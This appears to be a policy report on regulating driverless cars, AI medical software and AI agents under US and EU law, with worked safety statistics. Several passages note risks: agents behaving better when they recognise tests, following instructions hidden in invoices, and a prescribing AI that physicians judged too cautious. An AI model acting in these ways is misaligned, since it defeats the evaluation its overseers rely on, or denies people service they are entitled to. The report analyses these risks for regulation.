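Representative Gus Bilirakis, who chairs the subcommittee handling the bill, offered a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026). It adds the safety management system, the control of software changes and in-service monitoring to the safety case, but only as optional elements, although the UN texts rely most on these three. The replacement would still require manufacturers to report serious crashes and, every quarter, the miles their systems had driven.

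The subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reported that in mid-June the full committee still had no bipartisan agreement and its leaders hoped to attach the bill to a larger transport package. A separate bill that would require a safety case for driverless lorries had wider support, clearing its own committee by 62 votes to 2.

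### How much driving would prove a car safe

People die on the road so rarely per mile that it is hard to judge driverless cars by letting them drive and counting the deaths. This is a reason to use less direct evidence, such as arguments, audits and simulations.

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is

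(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find how high *p* could plausibly be after a clean run, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a run of that length without failures would happen less than one time in twenty. The true rate could be far lower, so the bound is not an estimate of it.

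Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial gives

*n* = 3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and they would have to do it without a death. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take even more driving, because it would require about 96 deaths, which at the rate for human drivers means 8.8 billion miles.

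Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release. This is the best reason for the UN approach. If no practical test can establish safety, an authority has to combine weaker kinds of evidence, and it needs an argument for what they show together.

### What the fleets' mileage can show

Driverless fleets have since covered distances that seemed far off in 2016. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, had recorded 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. The table compares that distance with the human rates that Kalra and Paddock used.

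| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate | Expected in 127 million miles at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 1.4 |
| Injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 98 |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 241 |

These 127 million miles are too few to tell us much about the death rate. Even with no deaths, the upper bound would be 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human average. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have about a one in four chance of driving that far without a death.

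Injuries are frequent enough to compare, because a fleet that drove like people would have caused or suffered around a hundred. Waymo's own comparison with human drivers in the same cities found roughly 80% fewer crashes with injuries, and chance cannot explain a gap of that size over so many miles. This is good evidence that the cars crash less often on the city streets where they mostly drove. Applying the result to deaths requires assuming that deaths fall in proportion to injuries, which is plausible but not proven by the mileage.

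Waymo's total may well have passed 275 million miles by now. That would not settle the question, because Waymo drove those miles with many versions of its software. An average can also hide a specific weakness. In 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended its freeway service after some of them drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal, and its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Construction zones make up a small share of all miles, so a car can handle them badly and still have an excellent overall record.

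Regulators can learn faster by counting near misses as well as crashes. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best was the distance to the vehicle in front. Given one crash and one ordinary stretch of driving, it would rank the crash as riskier about 88% of the time. The recordings were of human drivers, and software may drive differently before a crash.

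Regulators need the distance driven to interpret any count of crashes or other events. Consumer Reports makes this point about the crash reports that NHTSA already collects. Ten crashes in a million miles is a rate 100 times higher than ten crashes in a hundred million miles.

### The same sum for an agent

Suppose the company with the invoice agent wants to show that the agent pays the wrong party less than once in 10,000 invoices. By the same formula, it needs about 30,000 invoices with no wrong payments. One mistake would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the company would then need a total of about 47,000 invoices, with no second mistake, to bring the bound back down to 1 in 10,000.

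This is far easier than driving 275 million miles, because the company can run many copies of the agent at once against a simulated bank and finish in a night or two. Checking the results takes longer. A person would need 1,500 hours at three minutes per invoice, and a program can check only the invoices for which the company already knows the right answer.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the system stays the same. All three assumptions are harder to meet with agents.

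**Repeated similar tasks.** The 30,000 invoices might come from only 300 suppliers, with 100 nearly identical invoices from each. If the agent always treats a supplier's invoices alike, the company has in effect run only 300 trials, and the upper bound is 1 in 100. Usually the overlap is only partial. Survey statisticians account for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation within it. With *m* = 100 and a correlation of just 0.1, the 30,000 invoices count as about 2,750 independent trials, and the bound is roughly 1 in 900.

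**A change of use.** If all the test invoices were genuine but one in 1,000 is fraudulent in real use, an agent that falls for every fraudulent invoice will make ten times as many wrong payments as the test seemed to allow. The same problem arises if the company passes the test with its regular suppliers and then lets the agent deal with strangers.

The clean run applies only to the version that produced it. If the provider replaces the model, the count starts again at zero, unless the company has separate reason to think the change cannot affect payments. Rerunning the same 30,000 invoices helps only if nobody has adjusted the agent to pass them. Even without an update, the result becomes weaker evidence as the agent's memory grows.

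A rate of 1 in 10,000 may not be good enough either. A company that pays 50,000 invoices a year could expect up to five wrong payments, and the formula doesn't account for their size.

### What carries over to agents

Stated operating conditions also work well for a narrow agent. The company could limit its invoice agent to known suppliers, one currency and payments under $5,000, and require it to stop and ask when an invoice falls outside those limits. Waymo was able to suspend freeway driving without shutting down its service because it already distinguished between kinds of road. A company that similarly distinguished between new and known suppliers could stop its agent from handling new suppliers after a fraud and let it continue its other work.

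The UN texts also make one manufacturer responsible for the safety argument for the whole vehicle, both before and after release. For an AI agent, the natural candidate is the company that connects the model to the bank, much like a firm that completes an ambulance on a chassis bought from another manufacturer.

Proposals about handing control back to a person would also carry over to autonomous AI systems. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety council proposed that a driver should count as ready to take over only after responding appropriately to the request to do so. A manager who approves 200 payments in ten minutes would fail an equivalent test.

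Other parts of the approach depend on facts about driving. A car in trouble can usually pull over, although even this causes problems, and NHTSA has told companies to stop their cars from getting in the way of emergency crews. An agent halfway through a job may have no equally safe place to stop, for instance if it has cancelled an old supply contract and not yet signed the new one. In-service monitoring works only for harms that somebody notices. Crashes are hard to miss, but a company may discover a payment to a fraudster only when the real supplier complains weeks later, and may never discover that its agent leaked a document. Few people on the road are trying to make a car crash, while anyone who can send the agent an invoice may have a reason to deceive it.

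The largest difference is that driving is a single task. Conditions vary enormously, but every trip consists of moving a vehicle along a road without hitting anything, under existing traffic laws. Police forces have counted road deaths for generations, so there is a human record to compare driverless cars with, although people disagree about how to use it. The company could create a similar record for the invoice agent by auditing its clerks' past payments and working out how often they paid the wrong party. A general agent that both books travel and edits a customer database has no such record to beat, and its developer can't list its operating conditions without first deciding what it is not allowed to do.

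## Medical software: approving changes in advance and loosening supervision in stages

Reporting each change to the authority, as European car makers do, is manageable when products change slowly. Makers of medical software want to retrain their products far more often. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including software that counts as a device, now approves some changes in advance.

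The FDA ordinarily evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A manufacturer usually has to apply again to make a significant change, so a company that retrained its software every month might need twelve applications a year.

### The three parts of a change plan

A predetermined change control plan describes future changes to a device and how the maker will test them. The maker submits the plan with the application for the device. If FDA authorises both, the maker can later make those changes without applying again. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The current guidance for AI devices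 is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which followed a December 2024 version. A plan has three parts:

1. **Description of modifications.** This states what will change and how well the changed device must perform. FDA recommends a "limited number" of specific changes, as FDA Law Blog (2025) notes.
2. **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the maker will gather data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. The maker fixes the pass marks in advance. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different hospitals or clinics.
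3. **Impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

A plan can cover updates that engineers make by hand and updates that software makes automatically, which FDA calls "continuous learning".

### Retraining an X-ray reader

One of the FDA's examples is software that analyses X-rays of feeding tubes. A tube that ends in a lung instead of the stomach can kill the patient. The numbers below are invented to show how a plan for such a device might work.

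Suppose FDA authorised the software with a sensitivity of 94%, meaning it catches 94 of every 100 misplaced tubes, but it raises too many false alarms. The maker plans to reduce those alarms by retraining the software on images from more hospitals, without losing more than two percentage points of sensitivity. Statisticians call this limit a non-inferiority margin. FDA's example of an intensive-care patient monitor uses the same kind of limit, according to StarFish Medical, a device engineering company.

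The maker runs both versions on 1,000 new X-rays of misplaced tubes. The old version catches 940. The new one catches 12 that the old one missed but misses 15 that the old one caught, for a total of 937. Sensitivity has fallen by 0.3 points, but the true drop could be larger. Because both versions read the same images, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√(12 + 15) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0052, or 0.52 points

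The lower end of the 95% interval is then

−0.3 − (1.96 × 0.52) ≈ −1.3 points

This is within the two-point margin, so the maker can release the update if false alarms have fallen as planned. If the test had only 200 X-rays, with two gains and three losses, the lower end would be −2.7 points. The update would fail because the test was too small to rule out a serious loss.

Comparing every update with the version that FDA authorised also prevents small losses from adding up. If each update were compared only with the previous version, ten updates could each lose 0.9 points and pass, and sensitivity would fall from 94% to 85%. Similarly, a maker who seeks clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to this one must by law compare it with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

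| Change to the X-ray reader | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| Retrain on more images of adults, and pass every test | Release the update under the plan |
| Retrain, but fail the sensitivity test | Keep the old version, or apply to FDA |
| Read children's X-rays, when the approval covers adults | Apply to FDA, because the patients are different |
| Look for collapsed lungs as well | Apply to FDA, because the use is different |
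| Move a button on the screen, with no effect on safety | Record the change |

The FDA Group, a consultancy, also lists fixes for safety problems and recalls among the changes that don't belong in a plan. This makes sense, because a maker can't describe in advance how it will repair a fault it hasn't found.

### FDA's questions about generative AI

FDA has no settled policy on devices that use generative AI, such as language models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

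According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper identifies three sources of change: the device maker's own updates, a model's continuing evolution, and updates by the outside company that developed the model. FDA names change plans as one possible way to handle some of these changes. It also asks what to do when a maker can't fully specify changes in advance, according to Digital Health Insights.

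FDA is considering an approach in which evaluators would test the finished device and "not the foundation model standing alone", as quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A model developer could also give FDA confidential information about its model, including any commitment to announce updates, for device makers to cite in their applications. This information resembles the list of assumptions that a chip maker gives a car maker. Disclosure would be voluntary, though, and FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

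FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports this exchange. It argues that a study before sale measures one version, frozen months before launch, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is less confident that FDA will accept it. FDA has said that data collected after sale could fill gaps in the evidence for a device, but in her experience it has been reluctant to rely on such data. She adds that existing rules call for retesting when a maker changes the design, but a generative device's performance may drift without any identifiable change.

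### A change plan for the invoice agent

A plan would work best for the company's deliberate changes to its invoice agent. Before switching to a new model, for example, the company could run both versions on the same invoices, including fraudulent ones, and switch only if wrong payments stayed within a set limit.

But replacing a language model is a much broader change than retraining an X-ray reader on more X-rays, which mainly alters a skill that the test measures directly. The new model might differ in how it reads Portuguese, how often it asks for help, or how readily it follows an instruction hidden in an invoice. FDA wants a specific description of the planned change, and "We will install a newer model" is not specific enough.

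It is easier to decide which new tools can be approved in advance. A plan could allow the company to add a currency converter, but permission to edit supplier records should need a new approval because it would give the agent a new way to cause harm. European law makes a similar distinction with the term "substantial modification".

The provider may also update the model without telling the company. A contract can require a fixed version, and the company can check for itself. Innolitics proposed repeating a performance test every night to catch such updates. Suppose the company tests 500 invoices a night, and an update makes the agent pay the wrong party once in every 1,000 invoices. The chance that one night's test finds no error is

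0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

With new invoices each night, the chance of missing the problem for a week falls to about 3%, but if the company repeats the same 500 invoices, it may never notice it.

Changes that arise in use, such as the growth of the agent's memory, are harder to control because nobody decides to make them. FDA's treatment of continuous learning suggests a partial solution. The company could hold each day's new memories overnight, test the agent with them, and load them only if it passes. The delay might also be useful, since new bank details would no longer take effect within minutes. But the test would not include an invoice that a fraudster sends a week later to exploit one of those memories.

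Sometimes the agent stays the same and its surroundings change, as when the company takes on new suppliers or criminals invent a new fraud. No change plan covers this, because there is no update to test. The company has to find these problems by monitoring the agent's work.

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is trying a different method, in which software treats patients while doctors gradually reduce their supervision. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system writes patients' first prescriptions for acne. Prescribing normally requires a licensed professional, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules to see whether a new service is worthwhile.

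An adult patient pays $4.99 a month, answers health questions and uploads photographs of their face. The system then selects from a short list of preapproved treatments, all applied to the skin. It doesn't handle severe acne, and it refers patients who need other kinds of medicine to human clinicians, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

Supervision has three stages:

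1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
2. The system then issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, has this stage ending with the 500th patient. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes it as covering 500 patients of its own.
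3. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

These stages depend on the number of patients, whereas an FDA change plan depends on passing a test. A patient count is simple to enforce, but it doesn't set a limit on mistakes. Nolla also reports monthly to the state on how many patients it has served and any outcomes it has observed.

### What 100 or 500 patients can show

If doctors find no serious error in the first 100 patients, the 95% upper bound on the serious error rate is 3%, or about 1 in 33, by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for driverless cars. After 500 patients without a serious error, the bound is 0.6%, or about 1 in 167. If the second stage adds 500 patients to the first 100, for a total of 600, the bound is 0.5%.

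The table shows how easily the pilot could miss an error of a given frequency.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of none in 100 patients | Chance of none in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

The early stages would therefore probably expose a bad system but could easily miss a rare danger. For example, the system might mistake a skin cancer for a pimple, or prescribe a cream that is unsafe in pregnancy to a woman who hasn't said she is pregnant. If the service grew to 50,000 patients a year, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would affect 50 of them.

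These figures also assume that doctors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the upper bound after 500 patients doubles to 1.2%. A doctor who reviews the same blurred photograph as the system may make the same mistake. Weekly check-ins with patients should help, because they can reveal that a treatment isn't working.

Doctors catch far fewer errors when they review weekly samples. Suppose 1,000 patients join each month, doctors review a tenth of the cases, and the system makes one serious error per 1,000 patients. The samples would include about one serious error every ten months.

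Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If those cases resembled real patients and contained no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate would be about 3 in 10,000, far lower than the pilot can establish. But the company's published figure is the share of the system's recommendations that clinicians agreed with, which was more than 96%. The remaining cases could be harmless disagreements about which cream to use, or they could include dangerous mistakes.

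### Supervising a trainee

Hospitals supervise junior doctors in a similar way. A senior doctor checks everything at first, then checks less as the trainee gains experience. FDA's discussion paper also borrows from medical training and licensing, on the grounds that doctors aren't tested on every possible case either.

A supervisor can learn more about a trainee from a hundred good cases than the 3/*n* rule suggests, because the supervisor already knows a lot about people. The trainee has passed medical school, can explain a decision, and will probably recognise a strange rash as strange. Supervisors have much less reason to assume this about software, which may handle ordinary acne very well and give an equally confident answer about a condition it has never seen. Nolla's short list of treatments reduces this problem by limiting what the system can prescribe, but the system still has to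 recognise which patients it shouldn't treat.

Software can also treat thousands of patients at once, so a fault can spread much faster than one trainee's bad habit. But its maker can correct every copy at the same time, and a lesson from one patient can improve care for all the others. However, the correction creates a new version, and the supervisors have experience only with the old one.

### Objections from doctors and lawyers

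An earlier Utah pilot has drawn stronger opposition. Since December 2025, a company called Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. In April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, complaining that the board had learned of it only after it went live, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. State officials replied that they thoroughly vet each company's safety plan. They have since set up a joint working group with the board, and its members helped develop the Nolla pilot.

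Researchers have also raised medical concerns about the renewals, because some drugs need frequent dose changes and some patients' health can change quickly (Winship Cancer Institute, *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*). Doctronic's programme excludes drugs that require regular laboratory monitoring. The company also argued to Medical Economics (2026) that delay is dangerous, because a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills and waits three weeks for an appointment may skip doses and risk a stroke. This is a fair reply for stable patients who can't easily see a doctor, but it is weaker for acne, where waiting is usually less dangerous.

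The legal objection applies to both pilots. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. If Nolla's system is a medical device, it may need the FDA's permission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that supporters of AI prescribing say lawmakers should update the old rules, but that doesn't settle whether the pilots comply with current law.

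Doctronic's early results show how hard it is to judge such a system by doctors' agreement. In the first five months, its AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician then reviewed only the rest, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. After this review, at least one of the two physicians had agreed with the AI in 97% of cases. A second review of the recommendations the first physician had agreed with might have turned up new objections. The state has begun an independent review.

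The AI declined to renew the other 28% of prescriptions, and physicians thought it was too cautious in 31% of those cases. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Approving more may well help patients, but the tuning would change the system during its trial. Under an FDA-style change plan, the company would have to state beforehand how many more unsafe renewals it would tolerate, then test the new version against that limit before using it.

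## The EU AI Act: product law applied to agents

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers AI in many sectors, from recruitment to border control, while the FDA regulates software in only one. The Act takes its methods from laws on ordinary goods. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) traces it to a framework that governs more than 70 regulations and directives on products such as toys, radio equipment and pressure vessels. These laws share a vocabulary and a set of procedures.

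Lawmakers drafted the Act before companies used agents widely. Its critics mostly accept that it applies to agents, but they doubt that a procedure designed for toys and pressure vessels can show much about an agent's safety.

### The procedure

The full procedure applies only to "high-risk" AI systems. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that sells the system or puts it into service under its own name. A company that uses the system is a deployer, and one company can be both. The provider has to do the following:

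1. **State the intended purpose.** Everything later in the procedure depends on this statement.
2. **Manage the risks.** The provider looks for risks from the intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", reduces them, and repeats the exercise for as long as the system is in use.
3. **Meet the requirements.** The Act asks for such things as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are supposed to turn these phrases into something an engineer can test. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers.
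4. **Assess conformity.** Either the provider checks the system itself or a notified body does. A notified body is an outside organisation that a government has designated for the job.
5. **Declare and mark.** The provider signs a declaration, registers the system in an EU database and adds the CE marking familiar from toys and phone chargers.
6. **Keep watching.** The provider monitors the system in use, reports serious incidents, and repeats the assessment after a "substantial modification".

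European authorities must approve a car's design before anyone can sell it, but the AI Act is usually less strict. Outside regulated products such as medical devices, only biometric systems need a notified body. Other providers assess their own systems, much as American car makers do.

### Most invoice agents fall outside the strict rules

The Act can classify an AI system as high-risk for either of two reasons. The system may be a regulated product that already needs outside assessment, or a safety component of one. Or its intended use may fall within one of the eight areas in Annex III, which include education, employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit.

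Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, not its technology. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine categories, one of which closely matches the invoice agent. Agents in that category extract data from invoices, check them against orders and trigger payment. They are classified as high-risk only if they also assess creditworthiness.

An agent that can send $4,800 to a fraudster therefore needs no conformity assessment under the Act. Data protection law still applies to the names and bank details it handles. The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, would cover an agent sold as installable software but perhaps not one that a vendor runs as a web service. It also does not address harm that an agent causes in normal operation. Nannini and colleagues conclude that no European law fills this gap before an agent is sold.

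This is defensible for the invoice agent, because the company mostly risks its own money and so has good reason to be careful. It is harder to defend for an agent that could damage other people's records or accounts.

### Adding a credit decision

Suppose the company also lets the agent decide which individual customers may pay in instalments. The agent now assesses creditworthiness, so it is high-risk. If a vendor sold the agent to the company only for paying bills, the company has changed its intended purpose and becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

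A company that turns a product it bought into a high-risk system will need to know a good deal about that product. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the vendor must provide technical documentation, disclose "known limitations and failure modes", and give the company access for testing. But the vendor has none of these duties if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and many vendors will probably include that restriction.

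The early steps are manageable. The company could state the agent's purpose as paying invoices that match an order and deciding on instalment requests of up to $2,000 from existing customers. It could foresee that customers will exaggerate their income, staff will use the agent to vet tenants or job applicants, and fraudsters will hide instructions in invoices.

Accuracy is harder to assess because, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents*, measuring it assumes there is a right answer. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities may favour different families. A payment to the wrong supplier is plainly an error, but when an agent refuses someone credit, the company never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan.

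Results may not carry over from one setting to another. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its offices, and an improved version did much better than the first. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

The Act's human oversight rules require that people be able to stop a high-risk system and reverse its output. A company can easily reverse a refusal of credit, but it may never recover a bank transfer. For actions that nobody can undo, Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing them afterwards will not be enough if the remaining risk is unacceptable, and that a person should confirm them first. They also insist on enforcing limits outside the model, not only in its instructions.

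At the end of all this, the company signs its own declaration.

### When the agent changes by itself

A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Planned changes don't count, so a provider can describe and test changes in advance, in a way similar to the FDA's change plans.

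The definition works well for updates. The Commission's general guide to product law has a similar test for software, based on whether an update changes the product's function or performance in an unanticipated way, whether it raises the risk or changes the hazard, and whether someone then supplies the changed product or puts it into service.

Nannini and colleagues apply the definition to three kinds of change in agents. If the agent chooses among documented tools or looks up facts during a task, it is working as assessed. If it retrains itself on its own past decisions, and nobody planned for that, it may need a new assessment. The hardest case is gradual drift. For example, the agent might record that managers often overrule its refusals and slowly become more lenient. Because nobody has released an update, the modification has no obvious date.

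Their remedy is to save snapshots of the agent's memory, tools and rules, and to compare its behaviour with what the provider originally assessed. How well this works depends on volume. Suppose the agent approved 70% of requests during the assessment. With 1,000 requests a month, the standard error of the monthly approval rate is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 1.4 points

A rise to 75% would stand out. But with 50 requests a month, the standard error is about 6.5 points, so the company could easily miss the same rise. Even a clear rise might only mean that better customers are applying. To check, the company can use the snapshots to run the old version of the agent on the new requests and see whether it would have approved them too.

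Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot lawfully sell a high-risk agent in the EU if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This seems right, because a provider who can't detect drift can't know whether the original assessment still applies. But they wrote in April, and the July amendments have since postponed the requirements their conclusion relies on.

### A general assistant

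An assistant that reads its owner's email, edits documents, browses the web and runs code might summarise a meeting one day and, at its owner's request, rank job applicants the next. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use under the Act, even though the software has not changed.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft European Commission guidelines from May 2026, under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the same materials show that those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

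Nannini and colleagues likewise advise providers either to block high-risk uses both technically and contractually, or to build for the strictest rules that could foreseeably apply. Blocking is difficult because the assistant would have to identify "put these twelve PDFs in order of quality" as a request to screen job applicants.

If an AI assistant hands work to three specialised agents, the provider must decide whether to assess one system or four. The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its tools, but when an assistant finds a new tool on the web mid-task, its provider has no agreement with whoever runs that tool.

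The Commission holds that existing definitions already cover agents. In an FAQ quoted by Gardhouse and colleagues, it reasons that an agent contains at least one general-purpose model and usually has an interface, which makes it an AI system. The Act's definition of an AI system supports this, since it covers machines with "varying levels of autonomy" that may adapt after deployment and whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments". Lawmakers chose broad wording so that they wouldn't have to revise it for each new design.

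This is convincing about the Act's scope, but it gives a provider no guidance on writing a useful statement of purpose for a general assistant. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) write in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Act applies to agents "in principle, but falls short in practice". In early 2026, the Commission's AI Office still called its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

### Separate rules for the model

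The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build with them. Model providers must supply technical documentation, respect copyright law and summarise their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it, test it against attack, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. This category includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

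These rules apply even without an intended purpose, so they cover the model inside a general assistant even if the assistant itself is not high-risk. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, including four risks that providers of these models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also calls for testing models with tools attached, which is closer to how agents work than testing answers to single questions.

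But these are still rules for a component, and a fraudulent payment of $4,800 is not a systemic risk.

### Faroldi's objection

Federico Faroldi, who directs a research centre on reasoning and AI at the University of Pavia, thinks the difficulty is more fundamental than missing guidance. Faroldi (2026) argues in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation* that product-style risk assessment needs three things that general agents lack.

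- **A defined purpose.** "Helping users" is too broad to reveal any particular risk, but a narrower purpose would misdescribe what people buy a general agent to do.
- **A limited set of foreseeable misuses.** A coffee machine can go wrong in a few ways that its maker can list. An agent can combine actions in sequences that no developer anticipated.
- **Harms whose likelihood and severity someone can estimate.** An agent changes both as it acts, for instance by learning, or by sending an email that alters the situation.

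He does not think better data or more careful testing would help, because the problem follows from generality itself. In his view, the rules on systemic risk have the same problem, since they still require providers to foresee harmful effects. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs can also miss harm that builds up over a series of steps that are each harmless on their own.

### Principle or degree?

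Faroldi calls these failures conceptual, but he limits the claim to "sufficiently general" agents and accepts that ordinary risk assessment can work for bounded ones. He doesn't say how general an agent must be for the claim to apply, which makes at least the first two failures look like matters of degree.

Product law already handles products with broad purposes, such as kitchen knives and laptops. A broad purpose is tolerable for a knife because a knife can hurt someone in only a limited number of ways. A general assistant has broad powers as well as a broad purpose, but its provider can reduce those powers.

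Misuse is similar. The invoice agent could pay a fraudster through countless sequences of steps, but they all end in a payment to someone who is owed nothing. The company can test for that result and put limits on it without predicting the steps. This gets harder as the tools get more general. For an agent that can browse the web and run code, the list of bad results soon includes entries as vague as "does something harmful on a website".

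The third failure is more serious and comes closest to a failure of principle. Testing can't give a sound estimate of risk if the agent recognises tests and behaves better during them. This is a different problem from changing odds, which alone don't necessarily prevent risk assessment, since banks estimate fraud losses even though fraudsters adapt. Even a narrow invoice agent might behave better during tests if it is built on a capable model, so confining an agent to one task limits the damage it can do but doesn't make its test results trustworthy.

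### Measuring bounded agents, and giving laws to general ones

For bounded agents, Faroldi proposes measuring risk in one of two ways. An evaluator could compare the agent's performance with that of an ideal agent in the same setting, or could list the rules the agent must not break and add up the chances of its breaking them, weighted by how much each matters:

R = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + …

Here *p* is the chance of breaking a rule during one task and *c* is the cost of doing so. With invented figures, the invoice agent might look like this:

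| Violation | Chance per invoice | Cost | Expected cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the wrong party | 1 in 10,000 | $4,000 | $0.40 |
| Pays more than $5,000 without approval | 1 in 100,000 | $20,000 | $0.20 |
| Reveals a supplier's bank details | 1 in 50,000 | $10,000 | $0.20 |

The total is $0.80 per invoice, or $40,000 for a company that pays 50,000 invoices a year. Faroldi thinks such measures could go into harmonised standards, and they would suit the invoice agent well. But they need a lot of evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a violation happens less than once in 100,000 invoices takes about 300,000 invoices without one. Some violations, such as discrimination against a customer, also have no obvious price.

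For general agents he makes a much more radical proposal, that developers should design them to treat laws as reasons for action instead of weighing the penalties for breaking them against the gains. His model is how the law governs people. It tells them what they must and must not do and holds them responsible, rather than stating their intended purpose and listing their foreseeable misuses. He argues that this works because people can respond to reasons. It is also necessary, because people are too unpredictable for physical restraints to cover everything they might do, and too opaque for others to be sure from their behaviour whether they accept a rule. He believes that sufficiently general agents will share these features.

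The features work against each other. Faroldi says that agents will respond to reasons "by construction if properly designed". But if nobody can tell from an agent's behaviour whether it accepts a rule or merely complies while watched, it will be very hard to check that it was designed properly. Societies tolerate the same uncertainty about people partly because people have money and liberty to lose, and an agent has no obvious equivalent. Faroldi recommends studying compulsory insurance and liability for developers, which would put much of the responsibility back on companies.

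His most practical recommendation is for the AI Office to commission an independent study that tests the Act's risk-management duties on agents already on the market and reports where those duties work. This recommendation doesn't depend on any of the points above.

### Who checks, and with what standards

In an analysis first published in March 2026, Gardhouse and colleagues worry as much about the Act's institutions as about its concepts. Industry holds most of the seats on the committee that writes the standards. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, and governments struggle to pay for the expertise they need. The Act also divides responsibility awkwardly between providers and deployers. Providers must design ways for people to oversee a high-risk system, but the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to implement them, even though they choose an agent's tools and permissions.

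The July amendments deal with part of the enforcement problem. The AI Office now has sole authority over most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. It would normally supervise a model company's own general assistant, while a national authority would supervise an invoice agent that another company built on the same model.

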